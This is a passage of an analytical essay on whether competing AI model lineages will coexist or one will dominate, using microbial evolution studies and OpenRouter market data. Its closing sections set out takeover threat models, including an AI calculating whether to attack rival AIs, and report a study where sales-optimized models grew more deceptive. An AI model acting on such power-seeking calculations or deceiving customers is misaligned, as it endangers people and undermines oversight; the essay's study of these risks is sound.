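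Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017) sequenced samples from all 12 populations every 500 generations (*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*). At least nine populations had split into branches that did not displace each other, according to Markov (2017) in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*, although well-mixed flasks with one sugar might be expected to produce a single winner. Some branches coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations kept taking over within each one (*Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection*). AI lineages could coexist in the same way if each new version replaced its own predecessor rather than its rivals.

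The best-studied pair of branches are called L and S because they form large and small colonies. They had coexisted for more than 30,000 generations when Le Gac, Plucain and colleagues (2012) examined them in *Ecological and evolutionary dynamics of coexisting lineages during a long-term experiment*. The second niche comes partly from acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release as they consume glucose. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* notes that no third strain emerged to replace both.

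Other populations split more predictably when researchers supplied both glucose and acetate from the start. In all ten populations described in *Can You Sequence Ecology?*, some bacteria came to grow faster on glucose but took longer to switch to acetate, while others grew more slowly on glucose but switched immediately. Each type could invade the other when it was rare.

AI lineages might create niches for each other too. For example, a lineage that writes a lot of code could create demand for one that finds bugs. But the split would last only if the first lineage couldn't become equally good at finding bugs without getting worse at writing code.

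Splits are not inevitable, and they can take a long time. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* says that new branches in Lenski's experiment took an average of about 16,000 generations to appear, or between six and seven years. It reports no splits in its own experiments with several kinds of microbe, which lasted up to about 3,000 generations. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how general stable coexistence is. Even in unshaken cultures, only about 10 percent of 1,000 yeast populations evolved coexisting types, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*.

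The daily routine may also encourage splitting, because a season of plentiful glucose is followed by one of leftovers. *Beware batch culture* predicts that such seasons favor diversification. It adds that when one type feeds on another's waste, the two become separate species only if the split can withstand mutants that would otherwise take over the whole population.

### Digital organisms and the supply of resources

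In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues studied the same process with short computer programs that copied themselves. Each population had 3,000 programs in a well-mixed environment. Programs could gain energy, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions, none of which the ancestor could perform. Each function drew on its own resource, so the reward fell as more programs performed it.

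The researchers varied the supply of resources over six orders of magnitude and ran 25 populations at each level. Diversity peaked at intermediate levels, where as many as six species evolved:

- When resources were scarce, the rewards didn't cover the cost of performing the functions, so the programs never took them up.
- At intermediate levels, a program could gain by using a resource that few others used. In one community of six species, each used more of at least one resource than any other species did.
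- When resources were abundant, using a neglected one brought no advantage. The species that copied itself fastest took over.

The intermediate communities were stable when the researchers turned mutation off, but further evolution could disrupt them. Occasionally a new species displaced two others at once, although the number of species often recovered.

Diversity fell at high supply partly because the population size was fixed. A growing population might have used up the extra resources and made them scarce again. For AI, the high-supply case resembles a market with a shortage of chips and unlimited demand for every kind of work. No specialty would be crowded in such a market, and the lineage that earned the most from each chip would have the advantage.

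### Image-capable models on Hugging Face

Some open-weight families have produced a distinct new type of model that can interpret images as well as text. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, traced their ancestry using Hugging Face records collected by Laufer and colleagues. The first image-capable model in a family appeared between about one month (Google's Gemma) and 26 months (GLM) after the family's first text model.

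Image-capable models rarely came from ordinary fine-tuning of text models. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes with text parents, only 50 (0.218 percent) were image-capable. The rates for merging and quantization were even lower. Of the 1,063 image-capable fine-tunes, 94.5 percent had image-capable parents. This is to be expected, because a text model usually needs an added component to take in images.

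Cebrian compares this to a founder effect, in which a few individuals start a new population and most later members descend from them. A few parents dominated at first, and the range later widened somewhat. Overall, the top three parents accounted for 48.9 percent of fine-tunes from one image-capable model to another. This figure is probably too high, because the calculation seems to leave out every parent except the 15 Cebrian lists, whose shares add up to exactly 100 percent.

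Many apparently new image-capable lineages may also be unrecorded branches of text lineages. About 60 percent of image-capable models had no recorded parent, but developers often build such models around an existing text model. The name of the second most prolific founder, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, includes the name of a text model, Mistral-7B.

These data show how a new type arose, but not whether it coexists with the old one, because they count published models rather than users. A model that handles images can also answer questions about text, so it could displace text-only models unless its extra abilities made it slower, more expensive or worse at text tasks.

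### Making models compete for credit

Developers can also maintain variety deliberately. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a method from Sakana AI that repeatedly merges models from a population and keeps the best results. Each training question carries a limited amount of credit, which models share in proportion to their scores. If nine models can solve only a math problem and a tenth can solve only a shopping task, each math model gets a ninth of a credit and the shopping model gets a whole one, so the rare skill survives.

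In one test, the researchers started with a math specialist and a specialist in acting as an agent, both built on Llama 2. They compared their method with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which puts no limit on credit:

| Model | Math score | Web shopping score |
|---|---|---|
| Math specialist | 74 | 0 |
| Agent specialist | 6 | 89 |
| Merged with limited credit | 40 | 87 |
| Merged with an ordinary genetic algorithm | 32 | 88 |

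With the ordinary algorithm, the whole population collapsed to a single solution. Limited credit kept the models varied for longer, which made later merges more productive. However, the aim was to produce one good generalist, and variety still declined as the weaker models dropped out.

The merged model had the best average score, but the math specialist was still far better at math. In a market, the specialist could probably keep customers who wanted only math. Markets limit credit in a similar way if demand for each kind of work is limited, which isn't guaranteed.

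Merging can also undo a split by combining two branches into one, much as interbreeding keeps animal populations from becoming separate species. Merging fails when models have diverged too far, so Abrantes and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models might form distinct species whose members can merge with each other but not with outsiders.

### Models that reproduce themselves

*Self-Replicating Language Models* tested populations of tiny models with less outside direction. Each model wrote a program that trained a new model to write the same program. Mistakes in the writing acted as mutations. In the main experiment, 100 models each had the same amount of compute, so those that took less compute to train could produce more offspring. The next generation was a random sample of all the offspring.

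Selection improved the population but didn't split it into coexisting lineages. Over 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies of their parents rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. Two mutations explain most of the improvement, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster. All 88 models in the last generation that could still reproduce had inherited both. Theory would predict competitive exclusion here, since every model had the same task and the same kind of budget.

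The study also followed single lineages with different tasks. One took 107 steps to evolve a perfect strategy for a simple block-catching game. But only one model survived each step, so these experiments couldn't produce coexisting types.

In another experiment, models copied and mutated their own weights instead of training offspring from scratch. Most populations with the highest mutation rate died out, and 12 others stopped changing after a mutation disabled the code that produced mutations. The study did not test models that copy their weights and then fine-tune the copy. That would be closest to how developers make new versions, so the results provide little evidence about whether commercial lineages will branch.

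### Can a specialist outlast the next general model?

A fine-tuned specialist may outperform its parent but lose to its parent's successor. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on legal work by 10 points, while general models improve by 4 points a quarter. The general models catch up after seven and a half months. If the specialist earns $60,000 a month until then, it brings in $450,000, enough to cover $300,000 of fine-tuning. If general models improve by 8 points a quarter, they catch up in half the time, and the specialist brings in only $225,000, which doesn't cover the fine-tuning.

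The developer can often start again by fine-tuning the new general model on the same data. The legal specialty then survives, even though each specialist model is soon obsolete. Something similar happened in the still tubes, where the same types of bacteria evolved repeatedly from the same ancestor. But the specialty lasts only if fine-tuning keeps improving on the general model. If general models learn to do the legal work almost perfectly, there will be little left to improve. Private data, low running costs or legal approval might protect a specialist for longer than a higher score would.

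### Are a base model's descendants independent competitors?

Whether one ancestral model can split into coexisting lineages depends on what would happen to its descendants if the base model disappeared. An adapter would stop working at once. Each new customer for the adapter also adds to the number of running copies of the base model, so the base lineage grows with it. A fully fine-tuned open-weight model could keep running, but its developer would eventually need a new base to keep up with rivals.

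If a base model had 50 percent of the market and five of its fine-tuned descendants had 10 percent each, counting them separately would give an effective number of 3.3 models. But if the base model's developer went out of business and nobody could switch to another base, all six would become outdated together.

Two lineages can coexist stably even when one depends on the other. In Lenski's experiment, S benefits from L's waste while competing with it for glucose. A legal specialist can likewise take customers from its base model while relying on that model's developer for the specialist's next version. If the specialist took so many customers that the developer stopped making new models, the specialist would soon suffer too.

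## What does the record of 2023 to 2026 show?

Model versions have lost most of their market share within months, while a few AI developers have kept theirs for years by releasing new versions. The balance between open-weight and closed models has swung widely. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. That evidence begins in early 2024, and records for 2023 are much thinner.

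### How quickly do versions lose share?

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed OpenRouter's history from 437 archived copies of its web pages and, for the last 22 weeks, from its data feed. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They estimated each version's revenue by multiplying the tokens it served by its list price, and combined many benchmark scores into a single capability scale.

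A version's weights never change, so it can't wear out, and it loses share mainly because customers find something better. The median frontier version lost half of its revenue share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty, measured from its fourth week on sale. Retirement came too late to explain this decline. Developers typically kept serving a version for 16 months, and it had only 2.5 percent of its peak share left by the time they announced its retirement.

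GPT-4o followed the usual pattern, rising to 18 percent of revenue and falling to under 1 percent about a year after its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a more extreme case. In early 2025 it had more than 80 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter, which put the effective number of versions below 1.6. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three quarters of its share within four weeks, although its price had not changed. Someone looking only at January 2025 could easily have concluded that one model was displacing all the others.

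Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications to check whether the decline came from applications losing popularity. They found that versions lost share inside each application at close to the rate on the whole platform. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest.

Turnover was even faster at Vercel, which also gives software developers access to many models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Vercel found a half-life of six weeks. Most traffic there went to models less than two months old.

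### Who takes the lost share?

Comparable models appear almost every week, so a version's losses are hard to match to particular rivals. Zhang and colleagues used old versions as a baseline. They assumed that a version at least 26 weeks old with an unchanged price has a constant appeal, so if such versions lose share as a group, the rest of the market must have become more attractive. They then attributed the loss to the products that had gained share.

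By this method, newer versions from rival developers took 84 percent of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year, and newer versions from its own developer took 14 percent. Price changes on older versions accounted for essentially none of the loss. List prices on OpenRouter rarely change, so competition reduces an old version's sales but not its price.

The split between successors and rivals depends on the assumptions. If customers see two Claude models as closer substitutes than a Claude and a GPT model, the developer's own successors account for about a third of the loss, and rivals still account for more. If the loss is measured against versions at least a year old, the rivals' share of it falls to 53 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's collapse right after its successor appeared also suggests that customers sometimes move within a lineage first.

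### A formula for obsolescence

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the rate at which an unchanged version loses share. Suppose that a version's share is proportional to e^(θk), where k is its capability and θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. If the version stays the same while every rival's capability grows by g a year, its share s falls at the rate

θ(1 − s)g

The factor 1 − s is the rivals' combined share. They named the formula after the Red Queen.

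For the whole platform, they estimated θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability and g at 1.03 standard deviations a year. A typical frontier version had a share of 1.6 percent, so the formula gives

2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78

log points a year. A fall of x log points divides a quantity by e^x, so the version would keep about 6 percent of its share. Among versions still on sale after a year, the separate accounting of who gained what gave a loss of 2.56 log points, or 8 percent left. Versions withdrawn sooner fell faster, and the researchers' central estimate for all frontier versions is 3.2.

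The formula also implies that versions should lose share fastest where buyers care most about capability. Zhang and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of use, estimating θ separately for each one from data up to May 2025. Nine of them are shown here, with predicted half-lives calculated from their predicted rates:

| Use | θ | Predicted half-life | Measured half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
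| Role-play | 2.2 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.2 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Technology | 2.1 | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Translation | 1.8 | 22 weeks | No decline |
| Science | 1.7 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Health | 1.6 | 22 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Legal | 1.5 | 26 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.5 | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

Across all twelve uses, measured rates were on average 0.96 times the predicted ones. When the researchers measured only versions released after May 2025, the average ratio was 1.03, but with an error range of 0.63 to 1.38. When they also took the growth rates and shares from the earlier period, as a real forecast would require, the results were too noisy to be informative.

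Translation is the clear exception. Translation customers kept adopting a version for most of its first year, and in 2026 versions more than a year old still handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent of programming tokens. Perhaps older models already translate well enough. If so, a cheap lineage that trails the leaders could survive on translation work.

The formula fits well, but it can't show whether lineages coexist stably. The demand model behind it assumes that buyers' preferences vary, so a version that stays one standard deviation behind the leader keeps about a fifteenth of the leader's share forever. The model therefore rules out, by assumption, exclusion in which a constant disadvantage drives a lineage toward zero.

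### How developers outlast their versions

A developer's skills, data and methods carry over into its next model, so they lose value more slowly than a version does. Zhang and colleagues looked at releases that improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leaders. The resulting lead in capability shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 percent, compared with 96 percent for a version's revenue share. The estimates are rough because they rest on a few dozen releases, and the plausible range for one estimate is 0.2 to 1.4 log points a year. The comparison is also between two different measures, a lead in capability and a share of revenue.

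Rankings by revenue show the same contrast more directly. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's internal records, which include what customers paid. In early 2026, only 35 percent of the ten highest-earning models were still in the top ten after twelve weeks, compared with 80 percent of the ten highest-earning developers.

A developer can last even if rivals take most of the share that each of its versions loses, because its new versions also take share from rivals' old ones. Suppose developers A and B take turns releasing a model. The newest version always has 60 percent of the market, the one before it 30 percent and the one before that 10 percent. Each version falls from 60 percent to nothing over the next three releases, and the rival gains two thirds of what it loses. Yet A's total share keeps alternating between 70 and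 30 percent.

Between early 2024 and May 2026, Anthropic's share of paid revenue on OpenRouter was mostly between a third and two thirds, though it exceeded 80 percent in early 2025. Anthropic had the largest share in 106 of 116 weeks, although the lead changed eleven times. It typically released a frontier model one week after a rival did. Zhang and colleagues describe the market as a "persistent oligopoly without tipping".

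Given the market shares of early 2026, their formula implies that a leading developer would lose 87 percent of its share within a year if it stopped releasing models.

### Which developers rose and fell?

OpenAI was the largest AI developer by revenue until Anthropic overtook it in 2026. The figures below are annualized, meaning they extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Most come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are approximate because they come from subtracting Anthropic's revenue from the two companies' combined total.

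| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | 30% |
| July to August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 62% |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion | 62% |

Anthropic's October figure comes from a regulatory filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's figure is about $20 billion lower than earlier reports suggested, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The two companies may not count revenue in the same way. Still, OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled between August 2025 and August 2026 while its share of the two companies' combined revenue fell sharply, and neither company displaced the other.

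On November 30, 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) puts Google's share of spending on the two companies' models at 51.5 percent, up more than ten points in a week, after Google launched Gemini 4 Neon. A single day's lead doesn't show much, especially just after a launch.

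Some developers lost market share. In the first week of December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 12 percent of all tokens. A year later, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed no models from xAI, Meta or the French company Mistral in the weekly top ten. Seven of the ten were Chinese, including models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Tencent.

A lineage can decline while its owner remains competitive. Meta's Llama models are no longer among the most used open-weight models, but the company's newer Muse models are near the top of Arena's chat ratings.

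### From Llama to DeepSeek

Leadership in open-weight models has shifted, as measured by downloads. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers received 17 percent of downloads and those from American companies and institutions 16 percent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and online communities.

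*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of usage on OpenRouter. OpenRouter earns fees by giving customers access to many models, so it has an interest in showing that customers want variety. Its token counts are still valuable because few other sources cover so many developers.

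Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models served 14.4 trillion tokens, Alibaba's Qwen 5.6 trillion, Llama 4.0 trillion and Mistral 2.9 trillion. At first, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of all open-weight use. By late 2025 no model had more than a quarter, and Aubakirova and colleagues described the market as a "pluralistic mix". Chinese open-weight models' share of all tokens, including those from closed models, grew from as little as 1.2 percent to nearly 30 percent in some weeks.

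The combined token share of open-weight models had not settled at an equilibrium. It was about a third when the study concluded that "the equilibrium is currently reached at roughly 30%", but OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that it rose from 31 percent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of November 23, 2026. It had also been high earlier, at 84 percent in the first week of January 2024, when the platform was tiny.

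Usage of open-weight models also became concentrated again. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that two DeepSeek models served 80.5 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. That is 38 percent of all tokens and roughly half of those served by open-weight models. DeepSeek was therefore about as dominant as it had been two years earlier, but with different versions.

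### Tokens and dollars give opposite answers

Whether the market has become more concentrated depends on the unit. Borri and colleagues' sums of squared shares for OpenRouter convert into these effective numbers:

| Effective number of | January 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by tokens | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Developers, by dollars | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Models, by tokens | 9.5 | 30 |
| Models, by dollars | 10.3 | 10.4 |

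Measured in dollars, concentration among developers rose by 72 percent. Spending was still spread over about as many models as before, and each of the leading companies earned money from several of them. Someone who counted only tokens would have concluded that competition was making the market less concentrated.

Open-weight models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because they are so cheap. In April 2026 they served 48 percent of tokens but received 15 percent of spending, so closed models' tokens cost about five times as much on average. By late November open-weight models had 78 percent of tokens and just over a quarter of spending, and closed models' tokens cost about ten times as much.

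Automated agents account for much of the growth in the use of cheap tokens. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026.

Many customers don't need the best model for this work. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found in August that six models that carried most of the traffic had about 77 percent of Claude Fable 5's performance at 2.5 percent of its price. This looks like a division into cheap and premium niches. The growth of open-weight models doesn't seem to have shrunk the premium niche, since spending on closed models grew at least sixfold between January and November 2026, though it might have grown faster without open-weight models.

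The niches also overlap. 陈 reports that in software implementation, the type of task on which OpenRouter's customers spend most, Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese model, came second with 10 percent. If models like Kimi become good enough for the most demanding work, price may no longer separate the two groups.

### How many models does a buyer use?

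If each buyer divides its spending among several lineages, a second or third lineage can survive without being anyone's favorite. Borri and colleagues report that the average account on OpenRouter has used more than five models, and that 70 percent of accounts have used at least two providers.

But most individual applications rely on one model. In April 2026, 35.8 percent used two or more, down slightly from 38.3 percent in January 2025. These figures may overstate how many applications use several models at once, because an application that replaces one model with another during the month seems to count as using both. The popular applications in Fradkin's study, which each used several models, may not be typical.

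One account can run many applications, which could explain the gap. Software developers may also try several models and then settle on one. This would help a new lineage get its first customers, but it wouldn't guarantee that they keep spending money on it. Most trials end quickly. Twelve weeks after first using a Claude model, 13 percent of accounts were still using one, compared with 6 percent for Meta's models.

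### Stable coexistence, slow exclusion or subsidy?

The survival of several developers has at least three possible explanations. They may coexist stably, the best may still be displacing the rest, or investors may be funding some that would otherwise fail.

Stable coexistence requires lineages to recover when they become rare. Zhang and colleagues found that developers' revenue shares tended to return toward the average. At the estimated rate, 37 to 55 percent of the gap between a developer's share and the average, measured on a logarithmic scale, would remain after a year. Stable coexistence would produce this pattern, but so would launches that raise a developer's share for a few months and then wear off. The sample also includes only developers with at least three versions, so it leaves out those that failed early.

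The rise in dollar concentration and Anthropic's growth both fit slow exclusion better. In the first seven months of 2026, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's rose by about 4 percent a week. At that pace, Anthropic would have had 99 percent of the two companies' combined revenue within another two years. But the ratio barely changed between the summer and October, and Google then challenged Anthropic on OpenRouter. If one lineage is displacing the rest, its lead should keep growing, but no developer's lead has kept growing so far.

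Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI and Anthropic both needed outside money in 2025. After paying for the computing power to serve customers, OpenAI had about $3.6 billion of revenue left, but it spent $8.3 billion on computing for research. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left and spent $4.1 billion. Even before salaries, this left OpenAI about $4.7 billion short and Anthropic about $2.6 billion short.

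These sums don't prove that either company would fail without subsidies, because fast-growing companies often spend ahead of their revenue. Anthropic's revenue has since grown about ninefold, but its commitments have grown too. According to EconoTimes, the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of purchase and lease costs by the end of 2030, mostly for computing. That averages about $108 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Anthropic also warns of slower growth in the same filing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

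Subsidy is an even more plausible explanation for open-weight lineages. When customers pay for an open-weight model on OpenRouter, most of the money goes to the companies that host it, so its developer has to finance the next version some other way. A free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among the ten most used models in early December 2026. Nvidia can afford this because it sells the chips that models run on, and Alibaba and Tencent also have large businesses outside AI. Government support may also matter, but these data sets don't include it.

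More than one explanation can be true. Price niches might keep both cheap and premium models on the market while investors decide how many developers share each niche. A long funding shortage would help distinguish the explanations. Lineages that coexist stably should survive it with lower spending, while those that depend on subsidies should disappear.

### How far can these data be trusted?

OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens. Its figures leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, and ChatGPT and other consumer products, where the developer can replace everyone's model in a day. Longpre and colleagues add that the figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. They prefer to measure open-weight use by downloads. Automated software inflates download counts by repeatedly fetching old models, so they counted only downloads of models less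 than a year old.

Other groups of users look very different. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that OpenAI's models made up 66 percent of the model mentions it studied in biomedical papers, and GPT-4 was the most cited model. A third of the papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic retired it. Publication takes months, which explains part of this delay, but scientists may also have reasons to keep using the same model.

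OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, so its early and late shares reflect different customers doing different work. A few large users may also be able to move the totals. Tencent's Hy4 Flash, new in November, reached the top five and then lost 65 percent of its traffic in one week.

The record is long enough to judge versions but not developers. Zhang and colleagues' data cover 138 weeks, which is more than eleven times the half-life of a typical version's share. They estimate that a developer's lead in capability has a half-life of 12 to 17 months, so the same period covers only two or three of those half-lives.

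## Would many surviving lineages mean that power is spread out?

One owner can control most of the lineages in a market, and many owners can share a single lineage. We therefore have to count owners and goals as well as lineages to judge how power is distributed.

In the earlier example of four lineages with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the effective number of lineages is 3.3. If one company owns the first two, the effective number of owners is only 1.9. Grouping the lineages by goal can give a different number again. Suppose the second and third lineages have different owners but both aim to win as many users as possible, while the first and fourth each have a goal of their own. The shares are then 40, 50 and 10 percent, and the effective number of goals is 2.4.

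Conversely, if 50 organizations of equal size run the same open-weight model on their own computers, there is one lineage but 50 owners. If each fine-tunes the model for its own purposes, there may also be nearly 50 goals. If nobody changes it, all 50 rely on values the developer chose, and one hidden flaw could affect them all.

### Hanson's clans

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which a few lineages do most of the work. The workers are brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains. All the copies of one person form a clan.

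Today the best lawyer has only so many hours, so employers hire other lawyers too. If employers could copy the best lawyer, they would have little reason to hire the second best. Factories could also produce ems very quickly, as Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show, so their numbers would grow until wages fell to near subsistence. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and the best clan's work sells for $1.20 an hour. A clan that is 20 percent less productive would earn 96 cents an hour, which is less than its running costs.

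Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. The book's *Introduction* describes most ems as copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs", though in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* he put the number at a few hundred.

Hanson expects several clans rather than one because different people are best at different jobs. His blog post *The Future of Inequality* cites data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. A few brands held most of the market in most product categories, but no brand had more than 75 percent of any category. Hanson thinks a few clans would dominate each occupation in the same way, and that probably no clan would have more than a third of all ems. Under that limit, the effective number of clans could be as low as 3, if three clans had a third each. If one clan had a third and 300 others shared the rest equally, the effective number would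 be about 9.

Occupations are the ecological niches in this argument. The argument works better for ems than for AI models, because Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. A developer can train one AI model for many occupations, and benchmark scores suggest that a model good at one kind of work is usually good at others.

Hanson's clans may not coexist stably either. In the chapter *Variations*, he expects the top few clans' share of jobs and capital to grow slowly, partly through chance changes in their wealth. He also expects the leading clans to discriminate against less common ones, which would be positive frequency dependence.

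A clan also may not act as a single power. Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that clans are better suited than any other organization to control by their members, because the members are so similar. A reader replied that their interests could still diverge. For example, the cheapest way for a clan to learn a new technology might be to train one member, shut down the others and make new copies of the trained one. Members who shared control equally would probably refuse, so the reader expected that the most efficient clans would not share it equally.

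### Are several powers safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the name "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They tentatively argue that several would be safer for humans. If each new AI had a 10 percent chance of sharing human values and one AI defeated all the others, humanity would have about a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs survived, about a tenth of them would be on humanity's side. Humans might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

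The argument that at least one of many AIs will probably share human values depends on their values being independent. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one of 20 independent AIs does is 88 percent. If all 20 inherit their values from the same base model, the chance is still 10 percent, however many owners they have. Separate lineages help, but less if their developers use the same flawed training methods. A few friendly AIs may also be too weak to protect anyone.

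Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, sees another advantage in having many AIs. If the first advanced AI turns out badly but can't take over, developers can learn from it and do better with the next.

To estimate which outcome is likelier, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AIs. The second starts to develop later than the first by a lag, L. Once developed, the first needs a time A to prepare and carry out an attack, and the second needs a time D to prepare a defense. The attack succeeds, leaving one power, if

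A < L + D

The time each AI takes to develop does not affect the comparison because it is the same for both. Suppose the attack takes 100 days (A), the defense takes 50 (D) and the second AI lags the first by 51 (L). The attack then comes one day before the defense is ready. If a shortage of computing power makes attack and defense each take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defense is ready after 126 (51 + 75). Scarce resources can therefore help to preserve several powers.

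The model's results for two AIs are not especially encouraging. In one example, someone expects a lag of months but attack and defense times of only days, with defense about twice as fast. Given the probabilities Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign to these beliefs, an attack would have at least a 92 percent chance of succeeding. They also argue provisionally, from cybersecurity research, that attack will be faster than defense.

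An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. If punishment by other AIs would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely. If an attacker has an independent 92 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it has only a 43 percent chance of defeating them all, and dividing its resources among the attacks would lower that further. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself. But if all ten rivals run the same open-weight model, one attack might work on every copy, and the chance of defeating them all could be nearly 92 percent.

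Encouraging more AI projects would shorten the lag between competitors, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs at all. Similarly, if AIs were more varied, one attacker would find it harder to defeat them all, but developers might need a different method to align each one.

Several powers could also fight each other for a long time, with humans among the casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such wars were likely enough, humanity might be safer gambling on a single AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favors having several powers, also lists the danger that many more groups could gain access to biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks.

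### Does competition eliminate costly values?

Even if most AIs start out friendly, competition could favor the unfriendly ones. Suppose two lineages would each grow by 5 percent a week if they reinvested everything, but one spends a tenth of its resources on people who can't pay, so it grows by only 4.5 percent a week. If nothing else differs, its share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent in about 18 years.

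Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favor selfish AIs is one version of this worry. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) considers a harder case, in which developers can already give AIs whatever values they like. Even then, good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" systems that pursue only growth and power. In a reply to Carlsmith, one writer estimated the expected loss from leaving such systems unchecked at about 20 percent of the future's value, and added that serious precautions would be necessary if space turned out to be hard to defend.

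Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can make AI less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. In the sales setting, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Real customers may punish deception once they discover it, so dishonesty might be less profitable over a longer period.

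The effect of selection also depends on who selects. A critique of Hanson on Econlib (2016) argues that people choosing whom to copy would mostly pick humble workaholics who are content to serve their employers. A thousand clans might then have much the same goals.

A value that puts a lineage at a fitness disadvantage can still survive if the lineage's niche is different enough from its competitors'. For example, some customers might pay more for a lineage they trust. If they pay enough to cover the cost of its good behavior, the disadvantage disappears.

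In a talk published in January 2026, Millidge argues that competition can even produce good values. Human kindness evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Anger has a similar origin, since it leads people to punish cheats. Millidge lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce recognizable values:

| Condition | Would AIs meet it? |
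|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | Not if one becomes far more capable than the rest |
| Both sides can gain from cooperation | Less often if each AI has a single obsessive goal |
| Cheating is possible, so agents need norms against it | Perhaps not, if AIs can read each other's minds |
| Agents remember each other and meet repeatedly | Probably better than humans do |
| Agents can communicate well | Probably better than humans do |
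| Agents can't calculate the best move every time, so they follow general rules | Perhaps not, if they have enough computing power |

Not all of these failures would be bad. If AIs could monitor each other perfectly, they might cooperate very well without needing to value honesty. They might also merge into one mind. Millidge thinks merging could lead back to a singleton, though its values would have to appeal to the minds that joined it.

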